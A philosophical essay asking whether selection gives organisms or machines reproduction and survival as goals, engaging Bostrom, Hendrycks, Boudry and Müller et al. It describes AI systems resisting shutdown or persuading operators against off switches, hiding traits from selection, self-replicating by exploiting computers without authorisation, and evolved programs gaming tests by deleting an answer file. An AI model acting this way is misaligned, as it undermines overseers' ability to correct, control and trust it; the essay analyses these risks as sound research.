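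Selectors make mistakes because they respond to signs such as sweetness, and a sweet fruit can be poisonous. Heylighen is right that selection weeds out organisms that systematically make such errors, but this may take a long time. Suppose that one animal in a hundred has an inherited dislike of the sweet poisonous fruit and therefore leaves 10% more offspring than the others. If offspring take after their parents, the ratio of avoiders to eaters starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. The avoiders become the majority when 1.1ⁿ exceeds 99, which takes 49 generations. Throughout that time, the eaters keep following their sense of taste, and the population changes without any individual having to notice an error.

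Heylighen describes an organism's instinctive values as its "internal representation of the fitness demands" of natural selection, which is a stronger claim than the berry example supports. Bitterness is a sign of poison, and avoiding poison used to help animals reproduce, but the animal can respond to bitterness without representing either fact. He compares selectors to school tests, which stand in for understanding and which teachers can come to pursue at its expense. The comparison is useful partly because it is imperfect. A teacher who teaches to the test can remember what it was meant to measure and feel bad about it, while the animal has no knowledge of what its selectors stand for.

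Heylighen also stresses that the selectors never combine their outputs into a single score. Hunger, fear, pain and attachment act on different parts of the problem and over different lengths of time. If he is right, fitness explains why the animal has these selectors, but the animal contains no overall measure of fitness for them to serve.

### Keeping reproduction as the goal

Some writers hold that organisms literally have reproduction as a goal. Crook and Crook, in a study of Tibetan marriage quoted by Symons, say that humans are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". Heylighen comes close to this view when he calls fitness the fundamental value of living systems and says they have an inherent drive towards survival, growth and reproduction.

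On the account of goals that Okasha finds most promising, an organism literally has a goal if an inner state, conscious or not, represents the outcome and helps to produce the behaviour. Some animals probably meet this standard for some goals. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests, using rats that press a lever for food. A rat should stop pressing when experimenters make the food unattractive to it, and it should change what it does when a different action starts to deliver the food. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests, and Okasha thinks the second is stricter than it needs to be. Piping plovers that feign a broken wing adjust the display closely to a predator's position and movements, and Carolyn Ristau concludes that the bird wants to lead the intruder away from its young. Appearances can mislead, though, as with *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan detours to their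 prey but which experiments show follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

Even where an animal can literally be described as having goals, those goals are food and a safe nest rather than reproduction. To pass a version of Dickinson's second test for reproduction, the rat would have to change her behaviour when mating stopped leading to pups, and there is no evidence that she could. A defender of the literal reading could say that the goal is unconscious, but would then need evidence for it besides the adaptive behaviour it is supposed to explain. They could instead drop the requirement that a goal be represented, and attribute the goal of reproduction to anything that selection has shaped to leave copies of itself. Spiegelman's RNA molecules would then have that goal too, which few people who say that organisms aim to reproduce would want to accept.

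A more cautious claim is that reproduction is the organism's function. The term "function" usually applies to traits, but extending it to whole organisms is not absurd. Symons, following Grafen, treats fitness as the average number of offspring left by animals of a given *design*, and one can ask what a whole design is for. Awkwardly, this implies that a couple who use contraception are failing to perform their function, even though their eyes, appetites and affections all work as selection built them. Symons rejects this way of talking. He says that a sixth finger departs from the design of the species, but that there is no "fitness-maximizing track" for behaviour to depart from. He may be too strict, since a thing can fail to perform its function without being broken, as a sundial does in a cellar. The larger problem is that even if reproduction is an organism's function, it doesn't follow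 that the organism aims at it, since a stag's antlers have a function but no aims.

Even Tooby and Cosmides accept as-if talk of fitness-seeking as a heuristic, provided that nobody forgets it is a metaphor. They compare it to physicists saying that a muon, a short-lived particle, "wants to decay". But an as-if goal is useful only if it predicts behavior well. The goal of reproduction predicts much about when a rat will mate or kill her pups, but it wrongly predicts that children raised together on a kibbutz will pair off and that rich people will have the most babies. One could say instead that organisms behave as if they were trying to reproduce *in the conditions their ancestors lived in*. This is a strange goal, but it fits the evidence much better.

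The philosopher Daniel Dennett would object to this contrast, because he denies that there is a sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, and adds that there can still be clear cases on either side. But Dennett's view doesn't support reproduction in particular as the goal. If an organism's goals are whichever ones are most useful to ascribe to it, then outside ancestral conditions sweetness, sex and status are often more useful goals to ascribe than descendants.

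### What remains of premise 4

Selection can build organisms whose behaviour is directed at outcomes, and it explains why those outcomes are ones that led to reproduction in past conditions or reliably accompanied it. This claim is weaker than premise 4, because it does not make reproduction itself one of the organism's goals. Reproduction is still the function that most of the organism's traits share, and in familiar conditions we can usefully treat it as if it were a goal.

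The weaker claim also changes what counts as fundamental. If the rat seeks food, warmth and mates, but not for the sake of anything further, then she has several fundamental goals on the weakest reading of the word, and reproduction need not be among them. Reproduction explains why she has these goals, but that does not make it another of her goals. Similarly, a person may crave sugar because it once kept people alive, without eating cake in order to survive.

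So a history of selection is not enough to establish what an organism aims at. We also need to know what its mechanisms respond to, and how they respond when those things no longer lead to reproduction. Similarly, knowing the standard by which someone chose or shaped a built object does not establish whether the object has a goal, or whether that goal matches the standard.

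## Why the argument does not carry over to manufactured objects

A thermostat does not inherit its behavior from ancestors that bred, as a rat does, because no thermostat has ever made another. We can apply the Darwinian argument's four premises to a thermostat, a car and a chess program to see how much of the argument fails without this kind of inheritance. The car and the chess program are harder cases because in some ways they do seem to have ancestors.

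### Four premises and three objects

Premise 1 requires a history of cumulative natural selection. A factory builds all thermostats of one model from the same drawings. If one performs badly, later ones will be no different unless a person hears about it and changes the drawings. Cars look more like a lineage, since engineers usually start from an earlier model. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that most products descend from earlier ones in this sense, but add that companies borrow features from each other and that engineers can make large leaps because they have some idea in advance of what a change will do. The earlier car also does nothing to bring about the later one, since engineers could learn as much from a car that had always been kept in a museum.

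A chess program has better heredity than any animal, because each download is normally an exact copy. But the program takes no part in the copying, since a server sends it the same way it would send a photograph.

Premise 2 concerns which variants multiply. Suppose a company plays two versions of its chess program against each other, and version A beats version B by 540 games to 460. For its main product, the company copies A. For a beginners' edition it may copy B, because B is easier to beat. The programs are the same in both cases, so only the company's wishes determine which one multiplies. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man selects only for his own good". Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will nevertheless meet Lewontin's three conditions, so some manufactured things may be exceptions. But where a maker chooses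 what to copy, a variant multiplies because it meets the maker's standard, which can be almost anything.

This leaves premise 3 without support, and the parts of these objects confirm that it is false of them. A rat's ovaries, milk and nest-building help to make more rats, but a thermostat's sensor, setting and switch do not help to make more thermostats. Nothing in a car builds cars, and the chess program's code only picks moves and draws the board. A feature like a handsome casing comes closest to being an exception, since it may sell more thermostats and so lead the factory to make more, much as a peacock's tail aids reproduction by attracting peahens. The rest of the thermostat would work just as well if nobody ever made another.

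Premise 4, which was the weak point of the argument about organisms, doesn't mention selection, so the missing history does not affect it. If an object's fundamental goal is whatever all its parts are organised around, then a thermostat has one, but it is to keep the room at 20 degrees, not to reproduce. The car has no such single end. A heavier body may protect the passengers better but burns more fuel, so the designers have to compromise.

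### Why machines need not want to survive

Writers who apply this reasoning to AI usually discuss survival rather than reproduction. Menezes describes the difference between evolved and designed systems in terms of utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. In his account, evolved creatures have the goal of persistence, an implicit utility function that nobody wrote down. Pain, hunger, loneliness, boredom and the desire for status are rough guides to it, much like Campbell's vicarious selectors. A designed system's utility function is explicit, like a chess program's score. Menezes thinks we should ascribe the desire to keep existing only to intelligent things that evolved, although people tend to regard it as a feature of all intelligent things. He thinks the only safe assumption about a designed system is that it maximises its utility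 function.

This warning against assuming too much is sound, but even the assumption Menezes keeps may not hold. A thermostat compares a reading with a setting and does not rate outcomes. Training a neural network involves an explicit score, but the trained network normally runs without using it, so the network need not aim at that score. Menezes finds it hard to say where a designed system's utility function is. It seems to belong to the environment, because the agent can query it but not control it. Yet the code that computes it, or at least the code that gives access to it, has to be part of the agent.

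He also regards genetic programming as an unclear case. In this method people generate many programs, keep those that do best at some task, and vary and recombine them over many generations. Menezes says one could call persistence the programs' ultimate goal, but they persist only by solving problems that people set. The case is less puzzling if we ask, as we did with the rat, what a program's own steps respond to. A program bred to sort lists compares numbers and swaps them, and nothing in it responds to whether anyone will copy it. An evolutionary origin does not by itself make persistence one of a program's goals, so Menezes's distinction is a poor guide to which systems aim to persist.

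In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun describe intelligence as an ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. By their definition, intelligence does not supply the goal itself. They argue that animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and propagate, and that animals' nervous systems also have a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". Intelligence and survival are therefore "decoupled" in AI, and intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

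Zador and LeCun also explain why people expect otherwise. We associate intelligence with social dominance because intelligence was key to dominance among our primate ancestors. If we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might not. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans live largely alone and do not seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

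The elephants and orangutans are good evidence that intelligence does not automatically bring a drive for dominance. But they evolved and try to stay alive like other animals, so they cannot show whether something that did not evolve would try to survive. Zador and LeCun's only support for the claim that AI would not is its lack of an evolutionary history, and "did not need to evolve" an instinct is a weaker claim than "will not try to survive". Even without an evolved instinct, an AI system could try to survive as a means to its other goals. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton appeals to such subgoals in response to the question of whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026).

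### Machines built to reproduce

Because the Darwinian argument does not carry over to manufactured objects, it gives us no reason to expect that such an object aims at reproduction. The object may still have that goal, since its maker may have built it in.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine would need a description of itself, which would seemingly have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this problem by using the description twice. A constructor, A, builds any machine X from its description, d(X). A copier, B, copies descriptions without interpreting them. A controller, C, makes A build X and B copy d(X), then inserts the copy into the new machine. Given d(A + B + C), the combined machine builds another A + B + C and supplies it with d(A + B + C), so the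 new machine can do the same.

Such a machine would have no ancestors that selection had favoured, yet all its parts would work together to make another one. The conclusion about organisms in premise 3 would therefore be true of it, although premises 1 and 2 would not. By premise 4, reproduction would be its fundamental goal, more clearly than it is the rat's, because the machine does nothing else.

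Computer viruses copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich point out that most of them reproduce without any source of variation, so selection has nothing to act on. They can reproduce because people wrote them to do so. Some self-copying programs respond to the existence of copies, which the rat does not. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, checked whether a computer was already running a copy, although its author had made it ignore the result about one time in seven. For a virus writer, spreading is usually a means to something else, such as stealing passwords. But in a program that only copies itself, copying is not a means to anything else the program does, so it could be a fundamental goal on the weakest reading.

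*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes programs that people designed to copy themselves, with no reward or objective. The experiments recast Atari games and robotics tasks as problems of survival, and complex behaviour evolved. A designer gave the programs the ability to reproduce, and selection followed. Reproduction must also have preceded selection at the origin of life, though without a designer, because selection cannot favour one variant over another until something reproduces.

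Synthetic organisms are a mixed case. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a chemically synthesised genome of only 473 genes, leaving out most of the genes it didn't need. They chose the genes so that the cell would grow and divide, but took them from a natural bacterium. The cell's ability to reproduce therefore comes from both its designers and billions of years of selection.

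### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

Most built systems do not copy themselves, so something else has to determine what they aim at, if they aim at anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any final goal could in principle be combined with almost any level of intelligence. He therefore rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out for itself what is worth pursuing. A final goal is fundamental on the weakest reading. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Arguing orthogonality published form* suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, because "intelligence" has too many other connotations.

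Bostrom contrasts an artificial mind with an evolved alien. It would not be surprising if the alien cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks such a mind would be easier to build than one with human values.

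Bostrom's main reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. Hume's theory of motivation supports the same conclusion. Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, and if so, an agent could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom's thesis could still hold if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent and never form them. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is the ability the thesis is about.

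Bostrom describes some weak constraints on the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that a combination can be logically possible but hard to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against concluding that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation just because few pairings of the two are impossible. Bostrom's argument supports only the claim that few pairings are impossible.

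Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, whereas the prediction that people will lose control of AI is about general intelligence, so an argument for existential risk cannot combine the two. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if this objection succeeds. But the objection raises the question of whether a system that could also reflect on its goals would keep counting sand.

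Orthogonality implies that intelligence does not give a designed system its goals, but it does not identify what does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that we can train a very capable system without any guarantee that it will have a particular final goal, such as human welfare. Bostrom suggests two ways to predict final goals despite this. If the designers are competent, the system will probably have the goal they meant to give it. If someone makes a digital copy of a human brain, the copy may inherit the person's motives.

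### Heylighen's objection from the frame problem

Heylighen denies that intelligence and values can be separated in this way in the real world. His first example is chess, where about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns give 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could rate them all, and outside games there is no limit to what might happen next. A machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites in its wooden parts, and then rust if it replaced those parts with metal ones.

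AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. An agent can act only if it ignores nearly everything and attends to what is relevant. Heylighen argues that values do this filtering. To an animal, a foul smell is both unpleasant and a sign of illness, so its knowledge and values evolved together. He says language models avoid the frame problem by absorbing human knowledge and values from the same texts. An agent guided only by a utility function would again face too many possibilities to consider.

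Chess is a good test of this argument, because chess programs play to win and beat the best human players. A program that looks four moves ahead, counting White's moves and Black's separately, has about 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences to consider. It then estimates how promising each resulting position is, for instance by adding up the value of the pieces. Heylighen discusses such rules of thumb himself. So there are too many possible futures for an agent to rate them all and pick the best, but an agent can still have one final goal and use good rules of thumb to pursue it.

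He could answer, correctly, that rules of thumb are specific to a problem. A chess program treats having more pieces as a sign that it will win, so a programmer who wanted it to lose would have to change that estimate as well as how it scores the final result. Part of what makes the program good at chess is therefore tied to its goal. However, a system can learn the right estimates by practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with separate training for each game and no human examples. The same learning method produced the rules of thumb that each goal required. This shows that the filtering need not come from human or evolved values, although success in closed games with fixed rules doesn't show that practice would be enough in the open world.

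Heylighen's account of organisms gives another reason to doubt his conclusion. On that account, an animal's many local selectors usually keep it alive and breeding, although nothing in it computes its fitness. If local selectors can serve an end as hard to compute as fitness, they could also serve paperclip production, provided that some process had shaped them to do so. Such a system might respond only to wire, steel and the sound of running machines, as the rat responds to food and warmth, without aiming at paperclips. The frame problem thus counts against the idea that a goal is a single formula that the agent stores and applies to every possible outcome.

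The orthogonality thesis does not require this picture. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent system might contain nothing that works like a human belief or desire. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* explicitly excludes goals that are too hard to compute. Its strong form of the thesis holds that pursuing a goal involves no special difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. Making the greatest possible number of paperclips is probably too hard, but making a great many is not. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay the equivalent of a million dollars for every paperclip, and points out that people would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence cannot be applied to such an odd goal. But it does not show that anyone could want paperclips for their own sake, because the people in the example want them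 only as a means to wealth.

Heylighen's objection is stronger against the claim that all pairings are equally likely. A language model learns facts and values from the same human writing, so its developers do not choose them independently. He imagines asking a very capable model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, and puts the probability that it will propose human flesh as a raw material at zero. That is too confident, because language models generally give some probability, however tiny, to every continuation, and their training texts include crime novels and, as he concedes, commentaries on Bostrom's paperclips. Still, learning from human writing plausibly makes some goals much more likely than others. This is compatible with Bostrom's claim about what is possible, since unlikely pairings can still occur.

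## Manufactured things that do undergo selection

Companies release new versions of their products, make more of the ones that sell and drop the rest. Lewontin's conditions also cover a breeder's choices, so a defender of the Darwinian argument can say that a chess program that spreads because its makers like it is a product of selection, just as a fast-dividing bacterium is. If selection then organises such products around being copied, they might come to have reproduction or survival as a goal without anyone building it in.

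### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks develops this objection for AI. He expects many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users want different things, and this supplies the variation. Heredity, which he calls retention, is easy to satisfy because developers can modify an existing system or train a new one on the same data, and one AI can imitate another. Fitness differs because people adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Chrome offered tabs and pop-up blockers and gained users, while Internet Explorer became slow and failed on many sites. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

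Chrome did nothing to produce Edge, so it is hard to call Edge its offspring. Hendrycks replies that retention does not require reproduction, only similarity between successive versions. Godfrey-Smith would probably not accept this, since he regards selection without reproduction as only part of the process. But *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports Hendrycks, arguing that something can be fit without having offspring if it influences the proportion of similar things in the population.

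Hendrycks also appeals to an equation by George Price, who showed what Fisher's theorem really covers. Let *z* be the amount of some trait a variant has and *w* the number of copies it leaves. If the copies are exact, the average amount of the trait changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies and the covariance measures how far having more of the trait goes with leaving more copies. As Hendrycks points out, the equation contains no biology. It also leaves open *why* some variants leave more copies, which is what his critics think matters.

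Hendrycks then argues that AI systems that meet the conditions will become selfish. Suppose two systems work equally well, but one is easy to switch off and the other is tightly integrated into its operator's daily business. The operator is more likely to switch off the first. A system might also last longer by persuading its operator that an off switch makes it unreliable, or by seeming more useful than it is. A system instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better. Hendrycks expects these traits to accumulate over many generations, each of which could take minutes or less in software.

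Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. In this sense, a lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish, and an AI that takes over someone's job often is too. This definition makes his conclusion easier to establish but less informative about goals. Electronic calculators spread while the clerks who used to do sums lost that work, but nobody would infer that calculators aim to spread. Hendrycks says that evolved AI systems may behave *as though* they intended to maximise their fitness, which is an as-if goal.

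### Darwinian spaces and dog breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that much follows from this. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations, which places populations in a *Darwinian space*. Its dimensions are features that come in degrees, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Typical animal populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Empires are marginal cases because, although some grow at the expense of others, they have no clear offspring.

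AI development is also far from the clear cases of Darwinian selection, partly because developers borrow from each other's systems, although bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on how far intelligent agents direct the process. Here, engineers' choice of which variants to keep matters more than their ability to predict which changes will help, because a breeder can get the desired result even from random variation.

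Biologists usually treat an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Control over reproduction also distinguishes *controlled selection*, in which people decide which variants to copy, from *uncontrolled selection*, in which variants spread by their own success at being copied. Controlled selection has made many breeds of dog meek and obedient, because owners kill dogs that attack people or keep those dogs from breeding. It has made other breeds aggressive, because some owners wanted aggressive dogs. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". AI weapons would be domesticated in this sense if an army fully controlled which ones were copied, even if it copied only the deadliest.

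Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two senses of "natural selection". AI development and dog breeding both meet the minimal definition, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, whose breeding nobody controls. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is crucial to which traits evolve.

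This is a good objection to inferring that AI systems will be selfish merely because they undergo selection. But it does not answer Hendrycks's example of the system that is hard to switch off, where a human operator chooses what to keep and still favours a trait they do not want. How much this matters depends on how strongly such traits influence people's choices.

### What a program gains by copying itself

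Suppose that 1% of the programs on a network have an inherited tendency to copy themselves, and that nobody controls the copying. Each of them leaves 1.2 copies for every one left by an ordinary program. The ratio of self-copiers to other programs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. Self-copiers become the majority after 26 generations. After 50, the ratio is about 92 to 1 (1.2⁵⁰ is about 9,100), so they make up about 99% of the programs.

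Now suppose that a company does all the copying and chooses the most useful programs. If a program's tendency to copy itself doesn't affect how useful it is, the tendency's covariance with the number of copies is zero, and the share of programs with the tendency stays at 1%, apart from chance fluctuations. If the tendency wastes effort and so reduces a program's copies by 5% each generation, the share falls below 0.1% within 50 generations.

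This model can also cover Hendrycks's example. Suppose some programs are awkward to remove, so operators keep 5% more of them each generation. Over 50 generations, these programs would grow from 1% to about 10% of the population, since 1.05⁵⁰ is about 11.5. Controlled selection can therefore favour a trait that nobody wants. But it would favour the trait just as much if the programs were awkward to remove only because of a badly written manual, so the trait's spread is no evidence that the programs aim to survive.

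Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can also work against harmful traits. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and is harder to understand. Competition favors safety if customers notice dangerous products and stop buying them. An operator may not notice becoming dependent on a program, though, because dependence is less obvious than a plane crash.

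### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Its abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three researchers recognise that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, but doubt that people can maintain it.

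According to a figure caption in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders chose traits that did not affect their control over an animal's reproduction. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive capacity, which may help a system escape control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have selected chess computers for cognitive capacity for decades, and that these computers are no harder to control even though they beat every grandmaster.

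Neither comparison is conclusive. A chess program improves only at chess, and no move it makes affects who copies it, whereas an agent that writes software and uses the internet is gaining skills that could help it copy itself. On the other hand, breeders did select for controllability when they bred dogs to obey, and AI developers likewise select for helpfulness and obedience as well as capacity. Greater capacity makes a system more able to escape, but Boudry is right that it does not by itself give the system a reason to escape.

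Müller and his co-authors also object that nobody has central control over AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then copy and modify the models. Boudry compares this to medieval farmers and dog owners, who bred their crops and animals through thousands of separate decisions. He argues that having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. Müller and his co-authors reply that even if the original company selects for docility, later users may select for virality or for evading filters. Boudry answers that people are still choosing these traits, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

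Virality is a harder case than Boudry allows. If a platform automatically makes more copies of whichever program spreads fastest, its owners control reproduction and have chosen the criterion for selection. But that criterion is success at spreading, so selection would favour much the same traits as if nobody were in charge. Boudry's summary in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) fits this case better: "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

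*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that breeders of complex AI will be able to test only its outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses on average, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will find nothing wrong. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. This shows that people can breed what they don't understand, but a rare failure in a dog does less damage than one in a complex AI. The objection matters less for the question of goals, because being hidden keeps a flaw from being removed but does not make it spread.

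Deception might spread among AI systems, because a system that understood how people select among them could hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this to protect itself only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness began. They add that natural selection could explain it only if selfishness built up over many generations while developers failed to select against it.

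*What Does AI Want?* goes further, with Boudry claiming that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. But his earlier essay says that companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, a model's behaviour does affect which traits its successors have. Retraining works against deception that people detect, which could give undetected deception an advantage. Such controlled selection with a faulty test could favour behaviour that *looks* honest, without giving any model the goal of being copied.

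### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two systems in which programs evolve show how selection with a breeder differs from selection without one. The ecologist Thomas Ray created one of them, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, and he ran it in a block of computer memory. The system introduced random errors and deleted programs, roughly the oldest first, when the memory filled up. Ray set these rules but did not choose which programs survived.

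Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used those of neighbouring programs. If copying time is proportional to length, a parasite with a host nearby can make about 1.8 copies in the time the ancestor takes to make one. Some hosts evolved resistance, and some programs evolved into "hyper-parasites" that exploited the parasites.

Selection in Tierra thus produced programs organised around being copied, as organisms are according to premise 3. But a parasite, like the rat, does not track whether it has descendants. It searches memory for a certain pattern of instructions and runs whatever code it finds there, and doing this was enough for its ancestors to spread.

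Similar experiments continue. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, cells on a grid die and pass on their inherited settings with no objective to meet. The paper says the population behaves as if it had "learned to maintain diversity", but notes that nothing in it is trained. In one run without a limit on growth, the grid filled up, few cells died, and the system settled into stable colonies. Copying alone did not keep evolution going, because new variants had little room.

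The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and others described in 2025, evolves agents that write software. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version on programming tasks, including bug fixes from SWE-bench and coding exercises from Polyglot. An agent's scores largely determine whether it has offspring. Because the agents' job is to write code, better agents may also be better at improving agents. In passages Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors count the system among techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people chose the tests.

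Boudry classifies the Darwin Gödel Machine correctly, because its variants multiply by meeting a standard that people set, even though no person writes each change to the agents' code. In Tierra, a mutation could spread just because it made a program copy itself more often, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine such a mutation would spread only if it also raised the agent's test scores. *Embodied artificial evolution* describes plans for physical objects that evolve in this second way, with people engineering both their reproduction and their selection.

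The makers' standard may still fail to capture what they want. In *The artificial life lesson*, adaptivesoftware describes two examples from GenProg, which repairs software by evolving it. When GenProg was given a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, so it produced a program that returned an empty list. In another experiment, the test compared the output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file. These programs spread because they scored well on the tests, whereas Tierra's parasites spread because they were good at copying themselves.

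Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model the cost of a wrong standard. In each generation one of two actions succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose *a*, because a lineage that always bet on one action would eventually die out. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the logarithm of the lineage's growth factor falls on average by

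*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose that *p* is 0.8 but the evaluator rewards lineages for being close to 0.6. Once they reach 0.6, they grow roughly 9% more slowly in every generation, a loss of about 0.09. Trying more variants gets them to 0.6 sooner but does not reduce the loss. Lo and Zhao note that natural selection can eventually correct the error, because lineages closer to 0.8 leave more descendants. This helps only if the makers wanted growth. If they wanted something else, such as a program that sorts lists, selection for growth could lead further away from it.

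### The ability to copy oneself

AI systems would have to be able to copy themselves without people deciding to make the copies before they could undergo uncontrolled selection. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite two recent evaluations as evidence that some can. In a 2025 evaluation, systems built on language models replicated themselves without being explicitly instructed to. In a 2026 evaluation, language models exploited security weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves onto those computers without authorisation. Müller and colleagues say that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but that it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

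A system may copy itself without having copying as its goal. An agent that can install software on another computer can probably install its own files there too, and it may do so because a copy would help with its task. An experimenter could adapt Dickinson's tests to find out whether copying was the goal. The experiment would check whether the agent still made copies when they didn't help with the task, and whether it changed its methods when the old ones stopped producing working copies.

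Uncontrolled selection does not require a goal of reproducing, however, and Spiegelman's RNA and Tierra's ancestor evolved without one. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition, that computers could evolve to succeed humans only if they learned to replicate completely without human intervention and kept getting better at it. But programs that depend on machines people own and power could still evolve, just as the rabies virus evolves although it needs its host's cells to copy itself. Their copies would also have to vary in heritable ways, and the copies of most computer viruses do not. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure when a system has become capable of evolving, because the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is otherwise hard to apply.

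*Robot Evolution* suggests keeping control of evolving robots by letting them reproduce only in a central facility, where people could count and test them and shut the process down. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the PNAS authors want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They argue that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

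Suppose that each self-copying program makes eight copies and then stops running, and that security software deletes 90% of the copies. Each program leaves 0.8 surviving copies on average, so the population shrinks. A variant with half the risk of deletion (45%) leaves 4.4 and spreads rapidly. If each program made only 1.5 copies, the ordinary programs would leave 0.15 and the variant about 0.8, so both would die out. Control can therefore be imperfect, but it has to keep the average number of surviving copies below one for every variant that arises. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, but still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

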